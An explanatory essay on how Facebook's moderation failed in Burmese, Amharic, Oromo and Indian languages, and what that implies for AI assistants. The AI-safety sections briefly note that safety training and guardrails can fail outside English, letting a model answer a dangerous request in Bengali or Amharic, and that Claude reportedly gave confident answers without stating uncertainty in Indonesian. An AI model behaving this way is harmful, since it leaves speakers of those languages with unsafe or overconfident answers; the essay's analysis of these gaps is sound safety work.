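# Content moderation in under-resourced languages and its lessons for AI safety

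## How platforms moderate posts, and what happened in Myanmar, Ethiopia and India

Content moderation means deciding which posts to remove from an online platform and how widely to show the rest. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and their competitors use both software and paid staff to do this, and they do it better in English than in most other languages. During the 2010s, Facebook gained hundreds of millions of users whose languages its software handled badly and few of its staff could read. In Myanmar, Ethiopia and India, posts that broke Facebook's rules against hate speech and incitement stayed online through periods of serious violence.

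Companies that build AI assistants now serve speakers of the same languages, and they rely on similar written rules, programs that score text for harm, and people who label examples. Whether the platforms' failures will recur in these assistants depends on what caused them. Explaining Facebook's failure in Myanmar, for example, requires identifying which parts of its moderation failed, because each part can fail while the others work.

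### From a post to a decision

Suppose someone in Yangon writes a Facebook post in Burmese that compares Muslims to dogs. Facebook's written rules, the Community Standards, determine whether the post is allowed. In 2018 they prohibited "violent or dehumanising speech" against ethnic groups and comparisons of those groups to animals, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). The post breaks these rules, but Facebook doesn't act on it until software or a person notices it.

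The software is a classifier, a program that scores text for a category such as hate speech. If the score passes a threshold the company has chosen, the system deletes the post or queues it for a human reviewer. Posts that users report also enter the queue. The reviewer compares the post with the rules and leaves it up, removes it, or limits its spread. The author or the person who reported the post can usually appeal the decision. A very small number of Facebook cases go on to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that the company set up to review its hardest decisions.

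*Update on Myanmar*, by Su, a Facebook product manager, describes much of how the company moderated posts in Myanmar in August 2018. According to Su, user reports in Burmese were rare, partly because most phones there displayed text in an encoding that clashed with Facebook's menus. The company was therefore investing in automated detection, as well as using about 60 reviewers who could read Burmese. It had also changed its rules to let reviewers remove false news that might contribute to imminent violence. It had banned several nationalist monks and their organisations, and barred other users from praising or supporting them on the site.

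Classifiers, human reviewers, user reports and appeals depend on one another. Engineers train a classifier largely on reviewers' past decisions, so a language with few reviewers yields few examples and a weak classifier. The company then needs users to report more of what the classifier misses, but users who cannot read the reporting menu will not report it. Appeals go back to the same few reviewers.

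For Human Rights Myanmar's recent report *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*, a local rights group monitored 612 hateful posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. Facebook deleted half of the 232 posts on its platform during the monitoring. People at Human Rights Myanmar who knew the language well then reported the remaining Facebook posts and appealed, but most stayed up. This is still a much better result than people could have expected in 2017.

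### What makes a language under-resourced

Specialists call a language under-resourced when it lacks what language technology needs, however many people speak it. It may lack data, meaning digital text that a program can learn from. It may lack evaluation, meaning tests that show whether a classifier or an AI model works safely in that language. Or it may lack institutions, meaning the trained reviewers, linguists, research groups and company offices that produce the data and tests and notice when something has gone wrong.

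Bengali shows that a language can have many speakers and still be poorly moderated. About 230 million people speak it as their first language, more than speak German or French, and it has newspapers, universities and a long literature. Facebook ranked it, with Hindi, as a priority for automated detection of hostile speech. Yet *Facebook has struggled to curb divisive content in India* (Saaliq and Pathi, 2021), an Associated Press report based on leaked internal documents, found that the company did not have enough moderators or content-flagging in India's local languages.

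These shortages have different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately. A company with money can hire reviewers fairly quickly. Collecting everyday Bengali writing with reliable hate speech labels takes longer, because people first have to agree on the labels. A missing test is the easiest gap to overlook, because without it staff at headquarters can't tell a bad classifier from a good one.

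### Three countries

Myanmar came online suddenly. In 2010, under military rule, 0.25 percent of its people used the internet. By 2016, after a managed political opening, more than a quarter did, and roughly 95 percent of those used Facebook, according to Samet, Arriola and Matanock (2025), in *Social Media Alone Isn’t Making Us More Intolerant*. Many people had never used any website other than Facebook. The growth was due in large part to the price of a SIM card, which fell from nearly 1,000 dollars to just over one dollar by early 2014, as Matt Schissler recounts in the *Journal of Genocide Research*.

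Hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine whom the government refuses to recognise as belonging to the country, is much older than that. The army drove them out in campaigns in 1978 and 1991–92. Communal violence broke out again in 2012, and an organisation of Buddhist monks, Ma Ba Tha, spread anti-Muslim rhetoric over the following years. On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group, ARSA, attacked government forces. The army responded with what it called clearance operations, in which soldiers killed and raped civilians and burned villages. About 700,000 people fled the country, and TIME reported at least 6,700 deaths in the first month. In 2018 Reuters and researchers at Berkeley collected Facebook posts that urged readers to shoot or exterminate Muslims, some of which had been on the site for as long as six years.

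On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first such ruling against a state in the court's history. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) reports that the judges counted among the evidence of intent the state's own hate speech, which had portrayed the Rohingya as subhuman and as a threat, and so helped create a climate for destroying them. The court ordered reparations, prosecutions and a safe return for those who fled, but *Rights groups urge sanctions after ICJ finds Myanmar guilty of genocide* (PBS News, 2026) notes that it cannot enforce these orders.

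In June 2020, the murder of Hachalu Hundessa, a popular Oromo singer in Ethiopia, set off mob violence and Facebook posts calling for revenge. That month, digital rights groups wrote to warn Facebook that such posts could lead to attacks on minorities. On 4 November 2020, fighting began in the northern region of Tigray between federal and regional government forces. It spread to neighbouring regions and lasted until a peace agreement in November 2022. Estimates of civilian deaths run as high as 600,000, according to Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023).

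All sides in Ethiopia's Tigray war committed atrocities. Amnesty found that content against Tigrayans was especially prominent on Facebook. Some of it came from the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, who in July 2021 called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" in a post that users shared more than 8,000 times.

India has a long record of violence between Hindus and Muslims, though no single event comparable to those in Myanmar and Ethiopia. It also has a Hindu nationalist party in government and more Facebook users than any other country. In February 2019 a Facebook employee opened a test account there and followed only the pages and groups that Facebook recommended. During the three weeks of the test, militants killed more than 40 Indian soldiers in Kashmir. Saaliq and Pathi reported that the account's feed filled with anti-Muslim material, fabricated news and photographs of corpses. The employee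 admitted that these weeks were unusual, but moderation matters most in such weeks. Facebook replied that the test had led to changes in its recommendations, that it now had hate speech classifiers in four Indian languages, and that the amount of hate speech people saw had fallen by half in 2021.

### The evidence that Facebook contributed to violence

Much of the public certainty about Facebook's role in Myanmar goes back to a remark by Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the United Nations fact-finding mission on the country. In March 2018 he told the Human Rights Council and reporters that social media had played a "determining role", and that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook, as TIME reported. The mission's written report, six months later, was more careful. In it, the mission called the role of social media "significant", described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted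 to spread hate, and judged the company's response "slow and ineffective", though improving. It said an independent examination was still needed of how far posts had led to real violence, and regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech for Myanmar alone. The mission named the army as the main perpetrator.

Six years later, a second UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, added the most concrete evidence so far. The Mechanism, which collects evidence for criminal trials, examined what 43 Facebook pages posted between July and December 2017, a period that starts 55 days before the ARSA attacks. Its report, *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), showed that the pages formed one network with clear ties to the army. They shared creators and administrators, often posted from the same internet addresses, and put up identical material within minutes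 of one another. The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reported that the investigators counted 10,485 items of hate speech. The Gambia drew on this analysis in court in its genocide case against Myanmar, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*.

Facebook took down the study's 43 pages in August 2018, a year after the expulsion began. It removed six because it linked them to human rights violations, and the other 37 because their operators had misrepresented who they were. Both reasons concerned who ran the pages, although the pages held thousands of posts that the investigators classed as hate speech.

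The company has conceded part of the case. "We have been too slow to prevent misinformation and hate on Facebook," wrote Su that same month. An assessment that the company commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility went further. Schissler quotes its conclusion that "posts have been linked to offline violence". However, Facebook can admit that it was too slow without admitting that faster work would have saved anyone.

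The best evidence on Ethiopia concerns what the company knew. Amnesty International found that in a 2021 internal document, staff rated the country at "dire" risk of violence and scored their own capacity to deal with inciting content there at zero out of three. A commission of UN-appointed experts concluded in 2023 that hate speech, especially online, had created a climate in which people became targets. Like the Myanmar mission, the commission asked for further independent investigation of how much hate speech had contributed to the abuses. Amnesty goes further and holds that Meta (the company's name since October 2021) contributed to them. It relies on internal documents and individual cases, above all the killing of the chemistry professor Meareg Amare after posts named him. Meta disagrees with the findings and has declined to say more while a lawsuit in Kenya continues.

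This evidence does not establish how much violence would have happened without Facebook. The army had expelled Rohingya twice before the platform existed, and soldiers acting on orders do not need to be incited by social media posts. Firmer conclusions require comparing people or places with more and less access to social media, and the few researchers who have tried this disagree.

Samet and colleagues surveyed 4,280 people across Myanmar in 2018 and asked whether they would accept a neighbour, colleague or spouse of another religion or ethnicity. Facebook users were more tolerant than non-users, and heavy users were no less tolerant than light ones. This counts against the idea that Facebook turned an otherwise tolerant public hateful, but it is a weaker defence of the platform than it seems, because Facebook users in Myanmar were also younger, more urban and better educated, all of which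 are associated with tolerance. A single survey taken after the expulsion cannot separate Facebook's effect on its users from how tolerant they already were.

Comparing places works somewhat better than comparing people. Most people in Myanmar reached the internet by phone, mainly through the Facebook app, so in *When Facebook Is the Internet*, the economist Tähtinen (2024) used mobile coverage as a stand-in for access to Facebook and checked whether covered areas saw more ethnic conflict. Overall they did not, but in the Rohingya crisis coverage was associated with a slightly higher probability of conflict, on evidence she calls suggestive. An earlier version of the study found that access reduced conflict on average. Because the findings changed this much between drafts, they should not carry much weight in either direction.

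Schissler argues that mass violence requires discipline within the majority as well as hatred of the minority, which in Myanmar meant silencing Buddhists who would object. Facebook, in his account, made threats against these Buddhists public, so others could watch and learn from them. He faults both sides of the debate for their framing, since most researchers have studied only whether speech about the Rohingya made readers hate them. If he is right, surveys of attitudes would miss this mechanism, as would classifiers that detect only insults to a minority.

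Moderators face a similar difficulty in India, where many Hindus use the phrase "Jai Shri Ram" (glory to Lord Ram) in simple devotion, but attackers have also used it as a battle cry. *Online speech and communal conflict* (Schutte, Karell and Barrett, 2025) compares posts from Koo, a now defunct Indian network popular with Hindu nationalists, with records of 99 attacks on Muslims and Christians in ten northern and central states between September 2020 and February 2022. When the phrase made up a larger share of Hindi activity on Koo, more attacks followed the next day. Fewer attacks followed when hashtags naming Kabir, a fifteenth-century saint whose ideas suit both Hinduism and Islam, made up a larger share.

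These associations disappeared during internet outages, as one would expect if online speech contributed to the attacks. But the data are thin. There were 99 attacks over about 530 days in ten states, or an attack on fewer than one state-day in fifty, and the outage test assumes that outages were unrelated to local tension. Even if the finding holds, a perfect hate speech classifier would have left all of these posts up because, as Schutte and colleagues stress, they broke no hate speech rule.

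There is strong evidence that Facebook hosted large amounts of incitement in languages it could barely moderate, that an army used it for organised propaganda, and that the company responded late. It is plausible that the posts added to the killing, but nobody has measured by how much. The link is more plausible for attacks on named individuals than for military operations. The moderation failures are still worth studying because Facebook had promised to remove such posts and did not.

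### How an AI assistant differs from a platform

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts as a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it will continue racist text as readily as any other. Developers then give it safety training. People, and increasingly other models, write or rate sample answers, and the training adjusts the model until it tends to produce answers like the approved ones, such as declining to help plan an attack or responding with care to someone who mentions suicide. The developer has a written policy, as a platform does, but training gives the model only a set of tendencies. Tendencies learned mostly from English examples may not hold equally well in Amharic.

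Many developers also add guardrails, which are classifiers that screen what the user asks, what the model answers, or both, and block anything that scores above a threshold. Like the program that scans Facebook posts, a guardrail can pass harmful text or block harmless text. Safety training and guardrails can fail independently. A model may answer a dangerous question in Bengali that it would decline in English, and a guardrail that works well in Bengali would still catch the answer. If the model and the guardrail were trained on the same mostly English material, they will probably fail together.

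The two systems resemble each other, but they differ in who writes the text. A platform spreads what its users write and cannot change the users. Facebook's engineers could only find and remove posts from the army's 43 pages, whose operators would have kept posting regardless. A model writes the text itself, so its developer can train it to write something else. This also makes the developer's task harder in an under-resourced language. Facebook needed software that could recognise hatred in Burmese, but a model has to write Burmese, and a clumsy or mistaken sentence about a medicine can cause unintended harm.

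Harm also spreads differently through posts than through a model's answers. A post becomes dangerous through its audience, and Facebook's recommendations enlarged that audience, as the Indian test account showed. A model's answer goes to one person, so the harm spreads only if the same flaw recurs in thousands of separate conversations or the user copies the answer onto a platform. The Myanmar investigators could connect the army's pages partly because the operators kept pasting identical material. If the operators had used a model to write a new version for each page, they would have left fewer such traces.

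Outsiders can see harmful posts more easily than harmful answers from an AI assistant, because most posts are public and conversations with an assistant are private. Reuters' reporters, local rights groups and eventually UN investigators could read, count and complain about posts, and most of what the world knows about Facebook in Myanmar comes from their work. Usually only the user sees an assistant's harmful answer, so no bystander can report it, and the user may have wanted it or may have no way of knowing that it is wrong. Outside researchers therefore have to write their own test questions. They can put the same question to a model in twenty languages and compare the answers, which nobody could do with the posts of 2017. But such tests measure what a model writes when a researcher asks, and the developers hold the logs of what people in Dhaka or Addis Ababa ask it.

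## How companies chose which languages to protect

People can post on Facebook in any language they can type, so the company never had to prepare for a language before its speakers arrived. Translating the menus takes fairly little work. Moderating a language takes much more, because the company has to translate its rules, hire reviewers who read the language and train classifiers on local examples. In 2021 Facebook offered its service in more than 110 languages, had reviewers for more than 70 and had published its Community Standards in 50, as Wired reported in *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*. Roughly 40 languages therefore had Facebook menus but no reviewers, and about 20 more had reviewers enforcing rules that users could not read in their own language.

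These totals also don't show gaps within languages. Arabic was the third most common language on Facebook, according to the Associated Press' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*. Iyengar's CNN article *Facebook has language blind spots around the world that allow hate speech* describes a study of Arabic moderation that an employee did for the company. The employee called Arabic "a family of languages", many of whose speakers cannot understand one another, and found few or no reviewers who knew the Yemeni and Libyan dialects.

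Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's choice of languages comes from Frances Haugen, a former product manager. In 2021 her lawyers gave internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress, and a group of news organisations obtained redacted copies. Fortune (2021) reported from these documents that Facebook had pushed for rapid growth outside the United States and Western Europe without providing the staff and systems to limit hate speech there. In her Senate testimony (Rev, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies on Children & Social Media Use*, 2021), Haugen attributed the problem to how the company was organised, saying that the teams responsible for growth worked separately from the teams that studied harm and that new growth projects regularly undid safety work.

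Facebook did not begin improving automated detection in Amharic and Oromo, Ethiopia's two most widely used languages, until the end of 2020. It had by then operated in the country for around fifteen years, according to Crisis Group's *What Facebook Does (and Doesn’t) Have to Do with Ethiopia’s Ethnic Violence* (2023).

### Ranking countries by risk

Platformer's *The tier list* uses leaked documents to describe how Facebook ranked countries for election protection. At the end of 2019, the employees responsible for preventing harm met to plan for the coming year's elections and sorted the world's countries into tiers. Brazil, India and the United States were in tier zero. Facebook set up "war rooms" for these countries, where staff monitored the network continuously, and alerted local election officials to problems. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy, in tier one, got most of the same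 help. Another 22 countries, in tier two, got no war rooms. Everywhere else, Facebook would act on election material only if moderators passed it up to the central teams. Ethiopia was in neither of the top two tiers, so the plan gave it no war room. Facebook later told its Oversight Board that it had run a temporary one for Ethiopia during the 2021 crisis.

Facebook also kept a separate ranking of "at-risk countries", where it thought its services might contribute to violence. Ethiopia seems to have entered this ranking by early 2020. Crisis Group found that it ranked high by then, and Platformer lists it among the countries that Facebook placed at highest risk that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook’s Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia* instead puts its entry in 2021, after the war had begun, which would mean that Facebook failed to foresee the danger. If the earlier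 date is right, Facebook recognised the danger months before the murder of Hachalu Hundessa and still had no hate speech classifier for either of Ethiopia's main languages when the fighting started.

Facebook's stated criteria were reasonable. *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (Sissons and Isaac, 2021) explains that the company reviewed the ranking every six months. Staff considered a country's long-term conditions, such as social tensions and past violence, drawing on regional experts and more than 60 outside data sources. They also considered how central Facebook's apps were there, and current events such as elections or atrocities. Sissons, the company's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that this followed United Nations principles, under which a business should weigh how severe and widespread a harm is and whether it can design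 an effective remedy.

An internal note on hostile speech in at-risk countries estimated that Facebook typically needed a year after making a country a priority to build hate speech classifiers and improve enforcement. But Facebook tended to start late, adding new languages "usually under crisis conditions," as Haugen told reporters. In Ethiopia, war broke out about four months after Hachalu's murder. If Facebook had begun a year's work on Amharic and Oromo the day after the murder, it would have finished about eight months into the war, so it needed to start in November 2019 to be ready when the war began.

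The team knew that the delay was a problem. Its note proposed building classifiers for countries with continuing violence and relying on rapid response tools where the violence was temporary. This was sensible triage for a team that had, in its own words, been asked to "firefight" an Indian election, clashes in Bangladesh and protests in Pakistan within a few months. But it means a country has to suffer prolonged violence before it qualifies for a classifier, which takes a year to build.

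Another difficulty is that Facebook ranked countries, while reviewers and classifiers work in particular languages. India was in the top tier and had a war room. For its 2019 election, Facebook deployed "40 teams and close to 300 people", according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT, and its researchers praised the result as a "surprisingly quiet, uneventful election period". Yet when TIME asked about hate speech detection, Facebook replied that its algorithms covered four of India's 22 official languages: Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Tamil. About a quarter of Indians speak neither English nor any of these four, and India's high ranking did little for them outside an election.

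By 2021 Facebook was also setting priorities by language. In the first half of that year it prioritized more than a dozen languages for automated detection, including Amharic and Oromo, partly because of the "risk of offline violence". Iyengar reported that, for the second half, researchers asked colleagues whether people in any at-risk country spoke a given language and whether the danger there was continuing or temporary. Sissons and Isaac add that the company hired moderators in 12 new languages that year, including Haitian Creole, Kirundi and Kinyarwanda.

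Sissons also defended the overall record by noting that the United Nations has only six official languages, while Facebook had native speakers moderating in more than 70. The comparison is weak because the United Nations does not run a service on which billions of people publish in the other languages.

### How much went to the United States

The best-known figure from the leak is that 87 percent of Facebook's misinformation budget went to the United States, which has about a tenth of its users. Mizzima, a Myanmar news outlet, and The Quint's *What Does Facebook Do to Filter Hate Speech and Misinformation?* both report it this way, but Haugen told the Senate that, as she recalled, 87 percent of the spending went on English. In a 2023 letter published in *Warner Presses Meta on Facebook's Role in Inciting Violence and Spreading Misinformation*, US Senator Mark Warner put the American share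 at 84 percent.

The figure probably began as a count of working hours. Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years* (2021), summarising the Wall Street Journal's reporting, states that Facebook employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling and removing false or misleading information. They spent 2.8 million of these hours, or 87.5 percent, on content posted in the United States. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021), citing The Atlantic, also describes the remaining 13 percent as staff hours.

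The figure is narrower than most accounts suggest. It covers misinformation, while the posts that mattered most in Myanmar and Ethiopia were mainly hate speech and incitement. It also comes from a year with a pandemic and an American presidential election. Facebook also paid outside fact-checking organisations, most of them based outside the United States, and the count may leave out their work. Still, if American users were a tenth of the total and received 87.5 percent of the hours, each received about 60 times as many as a user elsewhere, and none of these qualifications seems large enough to remove that gap.

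Facebook disputed the conclusion more than the number. A spokesperson told CNN that the company cracked down on abuse outside the United States "with the same intensity" and had spent $13 billion on safety since 2016. That worldwide total does not show how the company divided the money. Nick Clegg, then a Facebook vice president, denied that its efforts outside the West were inadequate but conceded, as Mizzima reported, "We need to do more."

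A fair division is harder to define. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, told The Quint that Facebook should divide its moderation budget in proportion to users. India would gain a great deal from this. Ethiopia would gain much less because it had only about seven million Facebook users, while the company had more than three billion users across its services. Ethiopia's proportionate share of the 3.2 million hours would be about 7,500, or roughly four full-time workers for a multilingual country at war. Dividing the money by risk, as Facebook said it did, would have served Ethiopia better if the company had actually done so.

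### Political caution in India

Missing classifiers and political concerns both limited Facebook's response to a network spreading anti-Muslim material in India. In an undated internal case study, investigators examined the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist organisation with close ties to the governing Bharatiya Janata Party. A single user in the network had generated more than 30 million views. The investigators wrote that "much of this content is never flagged or actioned" because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. They also wrote that they had not nominated the RSS for designation, "given political sensitivities".

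Once Facebook designates a group as a dangerous organisation, it can remove the group's accounts and other users' praise for it. Moderators can then remove an account because of who runs it, without first detecting each hateful post. Facebook had removed the Myanmar army's pages in 2018 on similar grounds. In India, political caution kept staff from using this remedy, which depended less on the classifiers they lacked. More Hindi reviewers would have helped with individual posts, but they would not have changed the decision about the network.

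The case study shows that the staff who might have proposed a designation did not do so, but it does not show that executives refused to act. The staff may have had legitimate reasons, since banning a mass organisation allied to an elected government would also have removed a great deal of lawful speech. A separate episode offers more direct evidence of a commercial motive. In August 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ankhi Das, who then led Facebook's policy team in India, had opposed removing hateful posts by BJP politicians because doing so could harm the company's business. IANS's *FB failed to flag India hate content* (2021) recounts the allegation and notes that Das later left. An internal study also mentioned a "political white list to limit PR risk", according to New York Times reporting cited by The Quint.

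Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told employees that Haugen's claims about the company "don't make any sense". On language, the company said it had added hate speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020. The case study is undated, so the investigators may have written it before the classifiers existed, or they may have found the classifiers too weak to count.

By October 2021, Facebook had designated Ethiopia's Oromo Liberation Army, a rebel group, but not the federal government or the Amhara militias, although human rights groups accused all three of atrocities. A policy of sparing whoever holds power would only partly explain these choices, because Facebook also had not designated Tigray's ruling party, which was at war with the federal government. Crisis Group observes that it is unclear how the company decided.

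### Which languages AI developers offer and test

An AI model acquires languages with even less planning than Facebook did. Facebook had to decide to translate its menus, but a model learns from whatever languages people have written online. Fortune (2025) describes the training text as coming from books, articles and websites. The model picks up some Bengali and Amharic from this text, but some of what it learns may be wrong because many datasets include machine translations. Aliya Bhatia, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Fortune that these can contain words no native speaker uses. A user who types a question in Oromo can get an answer in Oromo even if nobody at the developer ever discussed the language.

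Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a help page for customers using its Claude models, states that Claude is capable in many languages beyond those in its table of scores, and advises customers to test the languages they need. The scores come from Global-MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge available in 42 languages. An earlier version of the page used a test, documented by OpenAI, that professional translators had translated into 14 languages besides English. Developers' tests now cover many more languages than they did, but these tests measure capability, and a model that answers chemistry questions well in Yoruba may still help someone plan an attack in that language.

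Developers also publish safety results in the system cards for new models. The summary of Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports results for the model as a whole, including high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and among the lowest rates of over-refusal of any recent model. Overall rates are of limited use for judging safety in one language. For example, if 2 percent of the test questions are in Amharic and the model answers half of them unsafely, the overall rate of safe answers falls by only one percentage point.

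Less information is often available about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, lists the collection and labelling of both training and testing data as "undisclosed". A business that downloads such a model can offer it to customers in Burmese the same day, with or without guardrails. The business, which may have no safety staff, then decides which languages to serve.

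Even careful developers can be surprised by how their models behave in different languages. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) discusses research that Anthropic published in July 2026 on the values Claude expresses in different languages. Claude was warm and reassuring in Hindi, while in English and Russian it was more likely to challenge the user's assumptions. In Indonesian it tended to carry out requests without mentioning its own uncertainty. Presumably nobody chose these differences, but someone who asks about a medicine in Indonesian could get a confident answer without the warning an English speaker would have received.

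People can use an AI model in a language before anyone has checked that it is safe in that language, which is the same basic problem Facebook had. It should be easier to fix for AI models. Facebook needed reviewers for as long as people kept posting, but an AI developer can have native speakers write or check a set of test questions and then run the same questions before each new model's release. Anthropic advises customers to do their own testing, which is reasonable for a bank in Dhaka with Bengali-speaking staff but doesn't help people who use the app at home.

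### Whether revenue explains the gaps

Haugen attributed the neglect to money, telling the Senate that Facebook seemed to invest more in the users who earned it more, even though the danger might lie elsewhere. Senator Amy Klobuchar noted at the same hearing that Facebook had earned $51.58 in advertising per user in the United States and Canada in a single quarter. If low revenue per user leads to low spending on safety, AI developers will be tempted to neglect the same languages.

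Revenue per user clearly did not decide which countries got a war room. Facebook's tier list placed India and Brazil alongside the United States, and put Indonesia and Iran in the next tier, ahead of Canada and Japan, even though American sanctions left Facebook little advertising to sell in Iran. Since the tiers concerned elections, they partly reflect which countries were voting and which votes drew international attention.

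Revenue may better explain the slow, permanent work. According to a 2019 internal Facebook note, spending on human review was over budget and would require "real reductions" in capacity. The company made a profit of 29 billion dollars the following year. A more innocent explanation for small languages is that a classifier costs roughly the same to build whether seven million people use it or 400 million, so each Oromo speaker is expensive to protect. The cost per user cannot excuse the gaps in India, which had more users than any other country.

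Myanmar suggests that outside pressure can change how companies decide which languages to protect. Facebook expanded its Burmese review in 2018 after journalists and United Nations investigators exposed its failures, even though its users there had not become profitable. I expect AI developers would respond to similar pressure, but outsiders would find it much harder to expose failures because conversations with AI are private.

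Governments can also fund work on a language. Singapore's government, for example, has funded SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asian languages, including Burmese. A language can therefore attract investment without rich customers, although funding to build a model may not include funding to test its safety. Public funding also gives a government some influence over what counts as harmful, which would have been a problem in Myanmar, where the army ran many of the worst pages.

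## When software cannot read the script

When Facebook started investing in Burmese moderation, its software could not reliably read what people in Myanmar typed. Computers store text as numbers, called code points, and a font turns them into shapes on a screen. Most of the world uses Unicode, a standard that assigns every character its own code point. Su reported in 2018 that more than 90 percent of phones in Myanmar instead used a font called Zawgyi. Zawgyi uses the same range of code points as Unicode's Burmese characters but gives many of them different meanings. A stored post does not indicate which system its author used.

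Zawgyi solved a problem when it appeared in 2006. Its developer, Ye Myat Thu, said in Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode* that Unicode could not yet represent several common Burmese sounds. Activists and citizen journalists spread the font during the monk-led protests of 2007. Unicode's support for the script later improved, but by then people's phones and keyboards used Zawgyi, and so did their friends.

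### One word, several spellings

The Burmese word for Myanmar shows how the two systems differ. It begins with the letter *m* and a sign for *r* that curls around the *m*.

| System | Code points for "Myanmar" |
|---|---|
| Unicode | 1019 103C 1014 103A 1019 102C |
| Zawgyi | 103B 1019 1014 1039 1019 102C |

Unicode encodes the *r* sign as 103C and puts it after the *m*, which is 1019. Zawgyi puts the sign before the *m* and encodes it as 103B, which Unicode uses for a *y* sign. The two sequences have the same code in only three of six positions, although each looks right on a phone with the matching font.

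A search program compares the numbers, so it treats these as different words. *Fixing Burmese*, by Carr, Hoffman and Swartz (2018), who worked at Google, reports that in mid-2017 a Google search for the country's name returned about 3 million results in Unicode and 100,000 in Zawgyi.

Zawgyi also allows the same word to be typed in several ways. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Myanmar*, its fonts have up to eight code points for the *r* sign, each drawn to fit different neighbouring letters, and a vowel can come before or after its consonant. Frontier Myanmar's *Battle of the fonts* reports six ways to type the word "myo" that all look correct.

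This means a classifier needs more training examples. Suppose reviewers have labelled 700 posts containing a slur, spread evenly over six Zawgyi spellings and one Unicode spelling. A classifier that works on the raw code points gets 100 examples of each of seven apparently unrelated words. It could still learn all seven with enough examples, but Facebook lacked labelled Burmese posts. A Facebook official admitted to Reuters that the way fonts displayed Burmese made it hard for the company's systems to identify slurs. Human reviewers had less trouble, since anyone who knew Burmese and had the right font could read the post.

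### How Facebook converted the text

In 2018 Facebook stopped offering Zawgyi as a menu language to new users, but this did not address posts written in Zawgyi. Two of its engineers, LaGrow and Pruzan (2019), explain in *Integrating autoconversion* how the company handled those posts.

The first step is to estimate whether the author typed in Unicode or Zawgyi. Facebook replaced its hand-written rules for this with a method from Google's free myanmar-tools library. The library's model has learned how often each code point follows another in Unicode text and in Zawgyi text. For example, the code point 103B at the start of a word is strong evidence of Zawgyi, because in Unicode such a sign has to follow a consonant. The model scores each pair of neighbouring code points, positive if the pair is more common in Unicode and negative if it is more common in Zawgyi, and adds up the scores. In one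 of Carr and colleagues' examples, a total of about −24 meant the text was almost certainly Zawgyi, and in another, a total of about +11 meant it was almost certainly Unicode.

If the text is probably Zawgyi, Facebook converts it to Unicode before passing it to the classifiers. The classifiers then receive one spelling of "Myanmar" instead of several, and can learn a slur from all its labelled examples. Facebook added this step around September 2018, a year after the army began expelling the Rohingya.

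The remaining steps make posts readable on each user's phone. Facebook's app creates a short test string on the phone and measures its width. The code points in the string combine into a single character under one system and stay separate under the other, so the width shows which font the phone uses. The app sends the result to Facebook's servers, which convert each post to suit the phone. A Zawgyi user can then read a Unicode post and report it if needed.

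LaGrow and Pruzan stress that Facebook trained its detection model on public Facebook posts whose encoding it already knew. These posts are shorter and more casual than web pages, with slang, abbreviations and typing errors. A model trained on news sites would have learned which code points follow one another in edited prose, and could have misjudged the hurried comments that moderators most needed to read.

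The method is weakest on very short texts, including many threats and slurs, because they contain few pairs to score. If both systems are equally likely at the outset, a text with a total score of *s* has a 1/(1 + eˢ) probability of being Zawgyi. A two-word comment with a total of +1 still has a 27 percent chance of being Zawgyi. A comment ten times as long, with the same average score per pair, would total +10, and the chance would fall below 0.01 percent.

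Google's figures suggest that this weakness is manageable. In mid-2017 its model was uncertain about 20.5 percent of Burmese search queries, but most of those were identical before and after conversion, so a wrong guess did no harm. For the remaining 3 percent, Google could search for both versions. A platform could likewise run its classifier on both versions of an uncertain comment, though this would cause some more false alarms.

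LaGrow and Pruzan do not give a figure for how much conversion improved hate speech detection. Su had reported that Facebook itself found 52 percent of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the second quarter of 2018, up from 13 percent in late 2017. That rise came before the conversion, so it must have had other causes.

### The national switch

On 1 October 2019, Myanmar's government and technology industry made Unicode the country's default. Three mobile operators said they would use only Unicode from that day. The information ministry sent media companies an email, typed in Zawgyi, ordering them to publish in Unicode.

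The public switched more slowly. A month later, only about 15 percent of users of Bagan Keyboard, a popular typing app, were on Unicode, according to the Myanmar Times' *Myanmar switch to Unicode to take two years* (2019). Inquirer's *Code War* reported that anyone who switched early risked losing touch with friends who had not. Facebook's converter solved this problem on Facebook and Messenger, but not in other apps or in bank messages.

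A Facebook spokesperson told Frontier Myanmar that having all posts in Unicode would have "a big impact" on how much harmful content its tools found. This seems optimistic, since Facebook had already been converting posts to Unicode for a year before running its classifiers on them. Having all posts in Unicode could help only where the converter had made errors or Facebook had not used it. LaGrow and Pruzan admit that Facebook had no single point through which all text passed.

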